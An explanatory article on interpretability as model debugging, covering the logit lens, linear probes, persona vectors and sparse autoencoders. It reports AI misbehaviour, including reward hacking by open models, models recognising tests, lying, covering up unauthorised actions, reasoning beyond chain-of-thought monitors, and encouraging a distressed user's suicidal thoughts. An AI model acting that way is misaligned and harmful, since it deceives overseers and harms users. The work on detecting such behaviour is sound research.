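# Finding and labelling concepts inside a language model as a basic step in debugging it

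## What a concept inside a language model is, and why debugging might begin by naming it

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. For a language model such as Claude or ChatGPT, much of the work consists of finding internal quantities that correspond to concepts a person would recognise, such as the French language, flattery or a bug in a piece of code, and labelling them. A researcher who wants to know why a model flattered a user can then check whether a particular concept was present at the time and whether it affected the response. Finding and labelling these quantities is difficult because training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, without identifying any concepts those numbers come to represent.

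### From tokens to word scores

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, it looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model holds at one layer for one token. Llama 2 7B, a small model released by Meta in 2023 and often used in this research, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces about 13 million numbers, not counting those computed inside the layers.

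The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, and by the last layer the vector contains what the model needs to predict the next token.

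Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention copies information from earlier token positions, so the vector for "she" can hold information about the person "she" refers to. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (11,008 of them in Llama 2 7B), applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Each entry in the longer list corresponds to one neuron.

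The output matrix, or unembedding matrix, is at the top of the stack and has one row for every token in the vocabulary. To score "Paris" as the next word, the model multiplies the final vector entry by entry with the row for "Paris" and adds up the products. This sum is a dot product, and the resulting score is called a logit. The model then turns all the logits into probabilities.

The output matrix is the one place in the model where each vector is paired with a word, and the logit lens uses this pairing to interpret activations from middle layers. It multiplies an activation by the output matrix and sorts the scores to produce a ranked list of words. If the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", one can check at which layer "Paris" reaches the top of the list. The method needs no training and only one matrix multiplication. However, it assumes that a vector means the same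 thing in a middle layer as in the last one, which is often false. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the logit lens gives uninterpretable lists in earlier layers. The lists also contain only vocabulary tokens, so a concept such as "this conversation is probably a test" shows up at best as a scatter of related words.

### Concepts as directions

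Most methods for finding concepts rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. A direction is a fixed vector with as many entries as an activation. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the hypothesis's appeal to a 2013 finding about word vectors, the lists of numbers that older, simpler models assigned to words. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". This difference seemed to be a vector for gender, which one could add to the vectors for other words.

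*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the idea down as a sum. If an activation *h* encodes concepts 1 to *n*, and each concept has its own vector *c*, then

*h* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

The dot product *h* · *d* measures how strongly a concept is present in an activation *h*, where *d* is a vector of length 1 that points the same way as the concept's vector. For example, if activations had only three entries and the direction for French were (0.6, 0.8, 0), an activation of (2, 1, 0.5) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, so French is present. An activation of (−0.8, 0.6, 3) would score −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so it contains no French even though it is a longer vector.

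We have reason to expect networks to represent concepts as directions, because any later layer can then detect a concept in one step. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with a fixed set of weights, and the output matrix works the same way.

The direct evidence for some concepts is decent. Lee and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment on a small GPT model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The experimenters trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute a dot product and apply a threshold, to recover the state of the board from the model's activations. Probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones got 62 to 75% of squares right, while probes trained to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's reached 99%. The activations represented the board using a concept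 that the experimenters had not first thought of. Anyone debugging a model faces the same risk of testing for a human version of a concept when the model has a slightly different one.

The hypothesis combines several claims, which Lee and colleagues separate using a 2024 analysis by Kiho Park and co-authors. The first is that pairs differing in a single concept (king and queen, man and woman) all differ within the same small part of the space. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the third is that adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the model's output. Park and co-authors proved that the three claims coincide, given a suitable way of computing dot products, but their proof covers only the final layer, just before the output matrix. For the middle layers, where most interpretability work takes place, the evidence is experimental and covers one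 concept at a time.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent every concept as a direction, is false as stated. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged in a spiral. Researchers also looked for linear representations of relations that rarely appear in training text, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, and found none. Even word-vector arithmetic worked less reliably than its famous example suggests. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, is consistent with these findings, but Lee and colleagues object that almost no evidence could refute it. They found 447 papers in 2025 that used the hypothesis by name, and a large share of the literature assumes it to justify a tool. That seems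 reasonable as long as someone checks the assumption again for each concept, model and layer.

### Why the neurons do not already carry the names

Neurons are a language model's natural parts, but most do not appear to stand for a single concept each. A neuron may be active on passages about several things with no evident connection, in which case it is called polysemantic. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes how only a small fraction of all concepts is relevant to any given passage, yet the activations inside a language model are dense, meaning that every one fires to some degree on every input.

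The standard explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, only 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, because two random directions have a typical dot product of about 1/64 (one over the square root of 4,096). Reading one concept therefore picks up a little noise from each of the other active concepts. If all are active at equal strength, the noise is around 5% of the signal with ten other concepts, but with 4,096 it would be as large as the signal and make the reading useless. Superposition therefore works if concepts are sparse, meaning rarely active. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* gives this sparsity as the reason a network can pack its features together without losing performance.

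A concept's direction therefore has no reason to line up with any single neuron. It runs across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. According to the same primer, features will not simply emerge from studying neurons one at a time, but researchers could extract them from the compressed vectors afterwards or build models whose design discourages superposition. Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of single neurons, questioned this premise in 2026, arguing that supposedly tangled neurons may follow a logic that researchers have misread, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of press reports.

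Researchers have been linking concepts to parts of neural networks for most of a decade. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers. A user supplied pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, and a linear classifier learned to separate the two sets of activations. This gave a direction that the user could use to measure how much stripes mattered when the network recognised a zebra. The method required the user to choose the concept in advance. In 2023 OpenAI started with the neurons instead, and had GPT-4 write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The same year, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* treated uninterpretable neurons as an obstacle and split groups of them into a dictionary of features, using a second network called a sparse autoencoder. By 2024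 such dictionaries covered commercial models. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and showed that turning it up steered the model's text towards the bridge, and OpenAI extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. Writing descriptions of neurons and features has become a research area of its own, which Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

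### Naming as a debugging primitive

A programmer whose online shop charges the wrong total can pause the program at a chosen line and look at its variables. If the debugger shows "discount = 1.5", the fault is obvious, since no discount should exceed 1. The display is useful because a person named the variable. Someone who pauses Llama 2 7B at its fourteenth layer sees 4,096 unlabelled numbers for each token.

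In programming, a "primitive" is a basic operation used to build more complicated ones. To call concept labelling a debugging primitive is to claim that the other things one might do with a model's internals depend on it. Suppose a chatbot praises an obviously bad business plan. Reading the model means computing the dot product of each activation with a direction labelled "flattery" to see at which token it rises. Tracing means asking which earlier words or layers caused the rise, and how much it raised the scores of the words of praise. Editing means subtracting the direction from the activations and generating the reply again. The results can test a hypothesis about why the chatbot behaved as it did only if there is reason to trust the label, because the same arithmetic would run on a random direction.

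Eric Ho, chief executive of Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, makes the comparison with software debugging most explicitly. In his essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Ho calls for the equivalent of stack traces (the record of which routine called which before a crash) and of a debugger's view of variables while a program runs. Ho's example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter its users excessively. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt "off", and Ho argues that with better internal tools they might have traced that impression to a concrete change in behaviour and found its cause. This is conjecture, since nobody had the tools, but it illustrates the need well because the testers had noticed a symptom and had no clear way to investigate it.

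Goodfire has since built the idea into a product called Silico, advertised with the line "Build AI models the way you write software". The company says Silico decomposes a model into interpretable features and shows whether a prediction rests on real understanding or a spurious correlation. *Our Series B*, Goodfire's funding announcement, describes the company's platform as built on "interpretability-based primitives". AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists the product's tools as probes, sparse autoencoders, causal analysis and data attribution (tracing a behaviour back to training examples), along with an AI agent that plans and runs the experiments. All but the agent are established research methods, so published results on them are a better guide to what Silico can do than the company's description.

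Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, developed the analogy further in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025. He compared testing a model from the outside to debugging with print statements, where a programmer adds a line that prints one value, runs the program, and repeats. Each run gives only a few bits of information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A real debugger immediately shows the programmer how many of their assumptions were wrong. Gao argued from this that we should try to understand networks completely. A commenter replied that a plan for debugging would look quite different from a plan for complete understanding, which is probably unachievable because a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. This objection applies less to the modest version of the proposal, since a programmer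 can fix the discount without understanding the whole shop, and a handful of well-chosen labels might be enough to explain one failure.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing goal of decomposing models completely and towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's own incidents led it to make root-cause analysis one of the new priorities. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

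Until recently, an investigator could hope to find that out by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Lindsey expects this to work less and less well. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning in activations and less in writing, people investigating an incident need another way to describe that reasoning in words.

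### What the comparison with a debugger takes for granted

Someone debugging ordinary software can assume that a named variable exists, that the name refers to it, and that the program uses it, but labelling a direction inside a language model guarantees none of these.

Unlike a variable, which a programmer declares, a human concept may have no single counterpart inside a language model. The model may have several versions of it. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the hypothetical example of separate directions for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor, and suggests that the problem is more likely with harder subjects such as ethics. A direction found from examples of pets would then not activate on a passage about cat anatomy. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can also shift between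 layers and between languages, so a label that fits at layer 14 in English may not fit at layer 20 in French.

A label on a feature is somebody's guess, based on the examples on which the feature was active. A variable name in a program can also be misleading, but it refers to one definite quantity, and a reader can look up the code that computes it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that many of its GPT-4 features were active with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to the concept they seemed to encode, and that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. Researchers have since devised many checks, but Gao wrote at the end of 2025 that every existing technique scored exactly zero on the strongest metrics the field could come up with, so researchers had to use weaker ones.

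The easiest assumption to overlook is that the model uses the concept. In a program, one can search for every line that reads a variable, but in a model, information can sit in the residual stream without affecting the output in question, perhaps because it comes along with something else the model needs. A probe will still find it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reviews this problem and points out that being able to decode a concept does not imply that the model relies on it. A probe can even score well by memorising which words go with which answer, so researchers run control tasks, in which they give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those just as easily. Testing whether the model relies on a concept requires an intervention. Yanai Elazar and colleagues used a probe to locate a concept's direction, removed it from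 the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed. If performance does not change, a repair that targets the concept will not fix the fault, even if the concept was present and correctly named.

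## Finding the direction for a concept you can already name

The investigator whose chatbot praised a bad business plan can already name the problem, flattery, and can look for the direction that corresponds to it. They collect replies that flatter the user and replies that do not, run both sets through the model, and record the activation at the same layer and token position each time. They compute a direction from the two groups of activations, then check whether it separates flattering replies from ordinary ones in held-out examples. This often takes no more than a hundred or so examples, but it requires access to the model's activations, which in practice means using an open-weight model or one's own.

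The simplest calculation is the difference of means. Write *μ*₊ for the average activation over the examples with the concept and *μ*₋ for the average over those without it. The direction is

*d* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋

and dividing *d* by its own length gives a vector of length 1.

Suppose activations had only three entries, and the flattering replies averaged (2, 1, 0) while the others averaged (0, 1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0, −1), or (0.894, 0, −0.447) at unit length. Along this direction, the flattering average scores 1.79 and the other scores −0.45, so the midpoint is 0.67. A new reply with the activation (1.5, 3, 0.2) scores 0.894 × 1.5 − 0.447 × 0.2 = 1.25, which is above the midpoint, so we judge the reply to be flattering. The large second entry makes no difference, because both groups had the same average there.

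The midpoint is a sensible threshold if the concept is present about half the time. Someone watching for a rare fault would set it higher, at a level that produces tolerably few false alarms on ordinary replies.

### Difference of means or a logistic probe

A logistic probe finds its direction by fitting. It estimates the probability *p* that the concept is present as

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

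where *h* is the activation, *w* is a vector of weights and *b* is a single number that sets the threshold. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the average of −log *p* over the examples with the concept, and of −log(1 − *p*) over those without it, as small as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. If training arrived at *w* = (2, 0, −1) and *b* = −1.5, the activation (1.5, 3, 0.2) would give *w* · *h* + *b* = 1.3 and a probability of 0.79.

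*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains why the two methods can disagree even on clean data. Suppose that flattery moves an activation along (1, 0), and that enthusiasm, which varies a lot and independently of flattery, moves it along (0.6, 0.8). With enough examples, enthusiasm averages out of both means, and their difference is (1, 0). But each reply's score along (1, 0) still includes 0.6 times its enthusiasm, which makes the score a noisy measure of flattery. Logistic regression finds a direction closer to (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the enthusiasm direction and so removes enthusiasm from the score. This direction detects flattery better, but it doesn't match the change flattery makes to an activation.

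A logistic probe is better for detecting a concept, provided there are plenty of labelled examples, while difference of means is better for finding what the concept adds to an activation, for instance in order to subtract it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They wanted an image classifier to stop relying on the background when it identified birds, and a difference-of-means direction worked better for this than the fitted probes they tried.

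Difference of means is also safer with few examples because it doesn't fit a classifier to them. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a logistic probe can almost always separate 100 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random, so its accuracy on the training data is no evidence that it has found the concept.

### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the examples

Most researchers end up using a layer somewhere in the middle of the model. Some fix the layer in advance, as in *Persona Matters* (2026), which uses one layer at about half the model's depth for every trait. Others compute a direction at every layer and keep the best. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looked for signs that a model can tell a test from real use. It built 480 probes (six datasets at 80 layers) and, for each dataset, kept the probe that did best on a common test.

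Keeping the best of 80 layers inflates the score, since some layer will do well by luck. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured this inflation on published probes for the same concept. He randomly chose which prompt in each training pair to label as the test prompt, so the resulting directions carried no information about testing, and again kept the best layer. These directions still scored 70% to 116% as far from chance as the published probes. Choosing the layer on one set of data and reporting the score on another avoids this inflation.

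Which token's activations to read depends on where the concept should show up. One can read the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, or average over every token of the reply. Averaging suits a property of the whole reply, such as tone, but a five-token flattering phrase in a 200-token reply contributes only a fortieth of the average. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, instead read the marker that ends the model's turn. This marker follows the whole reply, has little meaning of its own, and is the same token in every example, so differences in its activations cannot come from the token itself.

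The number of examples needed to train a probe depends on how varied the concept is. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models and tested them on fourteen other sets of conversations. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example with the concept above a random example without it (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies came within a few hundredths of their best AUROC with 80 examples. Probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed at least 350, and cutting the set from 590 to 80 lowered their AUROC by up to 0.21.

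Checkervarty traced the gap to the variety of ways an assistant can fail to follow an instruction. It can, for example, refuse without cause, contradict a document it was given, or embellish. For any one kind of failure, a probe needed about 11 examples to make half its eventual gain, not many more than the 7 it needed for the other two concepts. But a probe trained on one kind of failure had an AUROC of only 0.80 on the others, whereas a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation scored 0.98 on the rest. It therefore seems sensible to list the forms a concept can take before writing any examples, and to write a dozen or more for each form.

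Sometimes a developer has only a few examples of the concept, as with serious misbehaviour that has rarely been seen. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found on spam and honesty tasks that with one to ten positive examples, using many negative examples worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, up to a point.

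### When the direction follows something else

Subtracting one mean from another keeps every difference between the two groups, including unintended ones. Suppose the third entry in the example above measures formality, and the unflattering replies happened to be more formal. The direction (0.894, 0, −0.447) then gives more formal replies a lower flattery score. A reply with activation (1.5, 3, 3), which is as flattering as the earlier one but more formal, scores 0, so the probe misses it.

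Matched pairs prevent some of this. If the investigator rewrites each flattering reply in the same register but without the flattery, the two groups have the same average formality and the direction becomes (1, 0, 0). The midpoint is now 1 and both activations score 1.5. Fel and colleagues used matched pairs of pictures. They placed each of 64 birds on both a water and a land background and averaged the differences, so that the bird cancelled out.

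Pairs are just as useful for testing. In most of Checkervarty's tests for harmful replies, each prompt appears twice, once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that only detects whether the topic is dangerous scores at chance.

Von Klinski and colleagues show how much this matters for lie detectors. They had three open models answer factual questions, first as an ordinary assistant and then in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, which gave 8,916 responses after filtering. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted the model's answer as an ordinary assistant. Most of the eight published probes they tested did well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came with a role-play prompt and every true one with the standard prompt, so a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting the prompt.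 They therefore placed both true and false answers after the same role-play prompt and tested the probes again.

They also built tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer is given in round brackets and a wrong answer in square brackets. A probe that detects compliance with the instructions instead of truth will score the wrong answer higher. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

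| Data used to train the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told to be honest or to deceive, then asked whether it lied | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
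| Simple statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The two probes that collapsed when the prompts matched had learned from examples in which the instruction revealed the label. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt still worked when they matched, but it did worst of all on the compliance test, despite having the largest training set of the published probes (almost 130,000 replies). Pairing replies to the same prompt removed differences between prompts, but dishonest replies still tended to be disobedient too, so more data of the same kind would not have helped.

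The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added questions on which the model was ordered to give the wrong answer, and labelled each answer by whether it was true, so obedient answers to these questions were labelled false. They designed the training data around that confound, so the probe's perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising. Its 0.976 on role-play is better evidence. Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, the probe based on asking the model whether it lied passed all three of the researchers' confound tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when the role-play prompts matched.

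The wording of the examples can matter as much as their content. Noël wrote six ways of announcing that a prompt was a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, then paired each test wording with each ordinary-use wording on the same tasks. Directions computed from the same pair of wordings on different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (the dot product of the two unit vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way). Directions from different pairs of wordings had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Across four models of increasing size, awareness of being tested appeared to rise with size under one pair of wordings and fall under another. Adding tasks doesn't fix this, and Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine wordings rather than the usual one.

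Noël also tried to separate the test prompts from the real ones in a standard dataset without using a language model. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained reached an AUROC of 0.993, while prompt length alone gave 0.595. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* had selected its probes on this dataset and compared them with classifiers based on prompt length and special tokens, but a length check would have shown little wrong. A word-count classifier takes minutes to run, and if it does as well as the probe, the probe's score cannot show that it found anything deeper than vocabulary.

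The last check is to test the probe on data from a different source. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that graded language learners' proficiency but did not generalize to new collections of learners' writing, apparently because they had picked up on which languages and topics went with which grades. Random splits of the original data would have hidden the problem, because the training and test sets would have shared those associations.

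### Persona vectors

Writing matched examples by hand is slow, but a method Anthropic published in 2025 automates it. The user names a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic", and briefly describes it. A language model then writes pairs of opposing system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and questions likely to bring the trait out, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the difference between its average activations in the two cases is called the persona vector.

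Following Anthropic's protocol, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) combines five phrasings of the instruction with twenty questions. It keeps twenty other questions for testing the vector. Another language model scores every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. *Persona Matters* counts only responses that score at least 50 on both. The activations are averages over the tokens of the response. Both sides answer the same questions, so the subject matter largely cancels out. Using five phrasings gives some protection against the problem Noël found.

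Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the method to saved copies of the open model OLMo-3 7B from different stages of its training. They could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. These earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, yet adding them to the finished model's activations still brought out the trait. Different directions can therefore bring out the same trait, so it is safer to speak of "a direction for evil" than "the direction for evil".

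The recipe scales well. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar one in *The Assistant Axis* to compute vectors for 275 characters, from "consultant" to "ghost", with 1,200 responses for each, and then did the same for 240 traits. They subtracted the average character from the model's default behaviour to get a direction that measures how far the model is acting as its usual assistant self. In a long conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress, the score along this direction moved steadily away from the assistant end, and the model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Someone debugging that conversation could use the score to find when the model began to change, which was well before the harmful reply.

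The method fails if the model does not produce the examples. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried 53 traits on two open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to answer whenever "evil" appeared in its instructions, which left no positive examples to average. They instead computed the vector in a fine-tuned variant of the model and transferred it to the original. Such refusals make debugging harder because the behaviours that safety training suppresses most strongly are often the ones an investigator wants to find.

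A direction built from a description of a trait can also change how a model talks about the trait without changing how it acts. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built directions for risk-taking in several ways and added each to the activations of four open models. Directions from personality descriptions, including one made with the persona-vector recipe, shifted the models' answers to risk questionnaires in 31 of 40 tests but shifted their choices in gambling tasks in 0 of 40. Directions computed from the models' own cautious and reckless choices shifted the choices every time and barely affected the questionnaire answers. If the problem is something a model did, the direction should probably be computed from cases where the model did it and cases where it didn't.

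### Goodfire's reward-hacking probes

Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task without doing what its designer wanted, for example by copying a solution from memory when told to work one out. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports it in 50 to 96% of attempts by three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for AI agents. Checking every transcript with a second language model is slow and expensive. A probe adds almost no time or expense, because it needs only one dot product per token on activations the model has already computed.

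Goodfire's researchers took the difference of means between activations on simple, synthetic examples of code. To see what the resulting direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages that scored highest along it. One was about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another described an image-processing system that cheated at its task by hiding information in a nearly imperceptible signal. Neither passage is code, so the direction does not simply reflect the style of the training examples.

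Both passages describe cheating, but a monitor has to recognise when an agent is cheating. An honest agent that reads a warning about hidden tests, or considers a shortcut and rejects it, might also score highly. Comparing pairs of transcripts that contain the same warning, with a hack in only one, could settle this. According to Goodfire, the probes catch hacks that monitors reading the chain of thought miss, and generalise well beyond their training data. It matters most here how often they flag honest attempts, because where 96% of attempts are hacks, a monitor that flagged every attempt would be right 96% of the time.

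Simple text searches may detect crude hacks as well as probes do. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports on a small model trained on arithmetic with a deliberate bug in the program that marked its answers. Probes detected the hacking almost perfectly, but so did simple searches of the output text. The model only learned obvious hacks, so the experiment didn't test the subtle ones that would justify using a probe.

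Goodfire could write its examples because people already had a name for reward hacking and knew what it looked like. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues argue in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* that any method that starts from labels or contrasting prompts is biased towards simple concepts that people know how to annotate, such as tense, pronouns or the language of a text. If the chatbot praised the business plan for a reason nobody has thought of, nobody will write the pairs of prompts needed to find it.

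## Finding concepts nobody has listed: learned dictionaries and the model's own neurons

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, from millions of unlabelled activations, so it needs no examples of any particular concept. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features. Someone investigating the flattering chatbot can then see which features were active when it praised the business plan, including some they would never have thought to test. The model's own neurons can serve the same purpose without training a second network, and in late 2026 several groups argued that the field had been wrong to dismiss them.

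### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

An SAE has an encoder, which scores every feature, and a decoder, which adds the features back together. For an activation *h*, the encoder computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*(*h* − *b*₀) + *b*)

where *W* has one row of weights for each feature, *b*₀ and *b* are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, *f*, holds one number per feature, and most of these numbers are zero. The decoder then computes the reconstruction

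*ĥ* = *b*₀ + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

where *m* is the number of features and each *d* is a feature's direction, a vector of length 1.

Suppose activations have three entries, the offsets are zero, and the dictionary contains a feature for French with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and one for flattery with the direction (1, 0, 0). A flattering reply in French has the activation (2.7, 1.6, 0.1). If the encoder's weights are (0, 1.25, 0) for French and (1, −0.75, 0) for flattery, French scores 1.25 × 1.6 = 2 and flattery scores 2.7 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.5. If every other feature scores below zero, the reconstruction is

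2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.5 × (1, 0, 0) = (2.7, 1.6, 0)

which misses only the 0.1 in the third entry. Taking dot products with the two directions would have given 2.9 and 2.7, because the directions overlap and each score would include part of the other concept. The encoder has its own weights so that it can correct for this.

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to minimise the average over many activations of

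|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The squared distance between *h* and *ĥ* is the reconstruction loss. The sum of the feature values is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 0.01, the example's total loss is 0.01 from the missing entry plus 0.01 × 3.5 from the two features, or 0.045. Without a penalty, the SAE could rebuild every activation from features that copied its entries, which would be no easier to read than the original numbers.

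The L1 penalty makes feature scores too low, because shrinking them reduces the penalty. When only one feature is active, the loss is lowest with its score λ/2 below its true strength. Many recent SAEs therefore use a top-k rule instead, which keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 2, the example gives the same result. The top-k rule avoids the shrinkage, but it keeps as many features for a comma as for the key word in a complicated sentence. Some variants set only the average number of features per token across a batch, and others learn a separate threshold for each feature.

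### Dictionary size and cost

Researchers have to choose the number of features before they know how many concepts the model represents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used four features for every entry in the activation and allowed 64 features to be active at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, that makes 16,384 features for one layer. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 was much larger, with 16 million features. Delisle and Tan trained each SAE for 20,000 steps on batches of 4,096 activations, drawn from 5 million tokens of Wikipedia articles.

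Covering a whole model takes many SAEs, because each one covers only one place in it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used ready-made dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B with eight features per entry of the activation vector. One of these has about 268 million weights, so a set covering the residual stream at all 32 layers has 8.6 billion, more than the language model itself. Most people would therefore benefit from checking whether somebody has already trained a dictionary for their model. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, hosts Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, among others, and offers over five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata.

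### How dictionaries go wrong

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary breaks one concept into several features. A small dictionary might have one feature for flattery, while a larger one has separate features for flattering someone's writing, looks and ideas. There is no single correct size, but an investigator who finds only the feature for ideas will underestimate how often the model flatters. The usual sign of splitting is a group of features with similar directions and nearly identical labels.

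Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose that business plans in the training text almost always come with flattery, and that the two concepts have perpendicular directions and are each present at strength 1. Representing them with two features gives an L1 penalty of 2, while a single feature pointing along their sum reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of only 1.41. Under a top-k rule, the single feature also leaves room for another. Training therefore favours an SAE with a "flattered business plan" feature, whose general flattery feature stays at zero on those passages. An investigator who looked up the flattery feature would find it inactive and wrongly conclude that flattery had nothing to do with the chatbot's reply. To catch this, one can train a probe for flattery, as in the previous section, and read the passages where the probe scores high but the feature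 is at zero.

Some of each activation is also missing from the reconstruction, and the cause of a bug may lie in the missing part. The standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which divides the average squared error by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Another check replaces the original activation with the reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting a leading SAE of the time at a single layer typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Reports had made the damage look small, because an increase in loss of 0.5 is much worse when the loss starts at 1.5 than when it starts at 4.5. In the replies, Leo Gao agreed that compute was the right measure, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind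 thought it was hard to convert loss to compute accurately.

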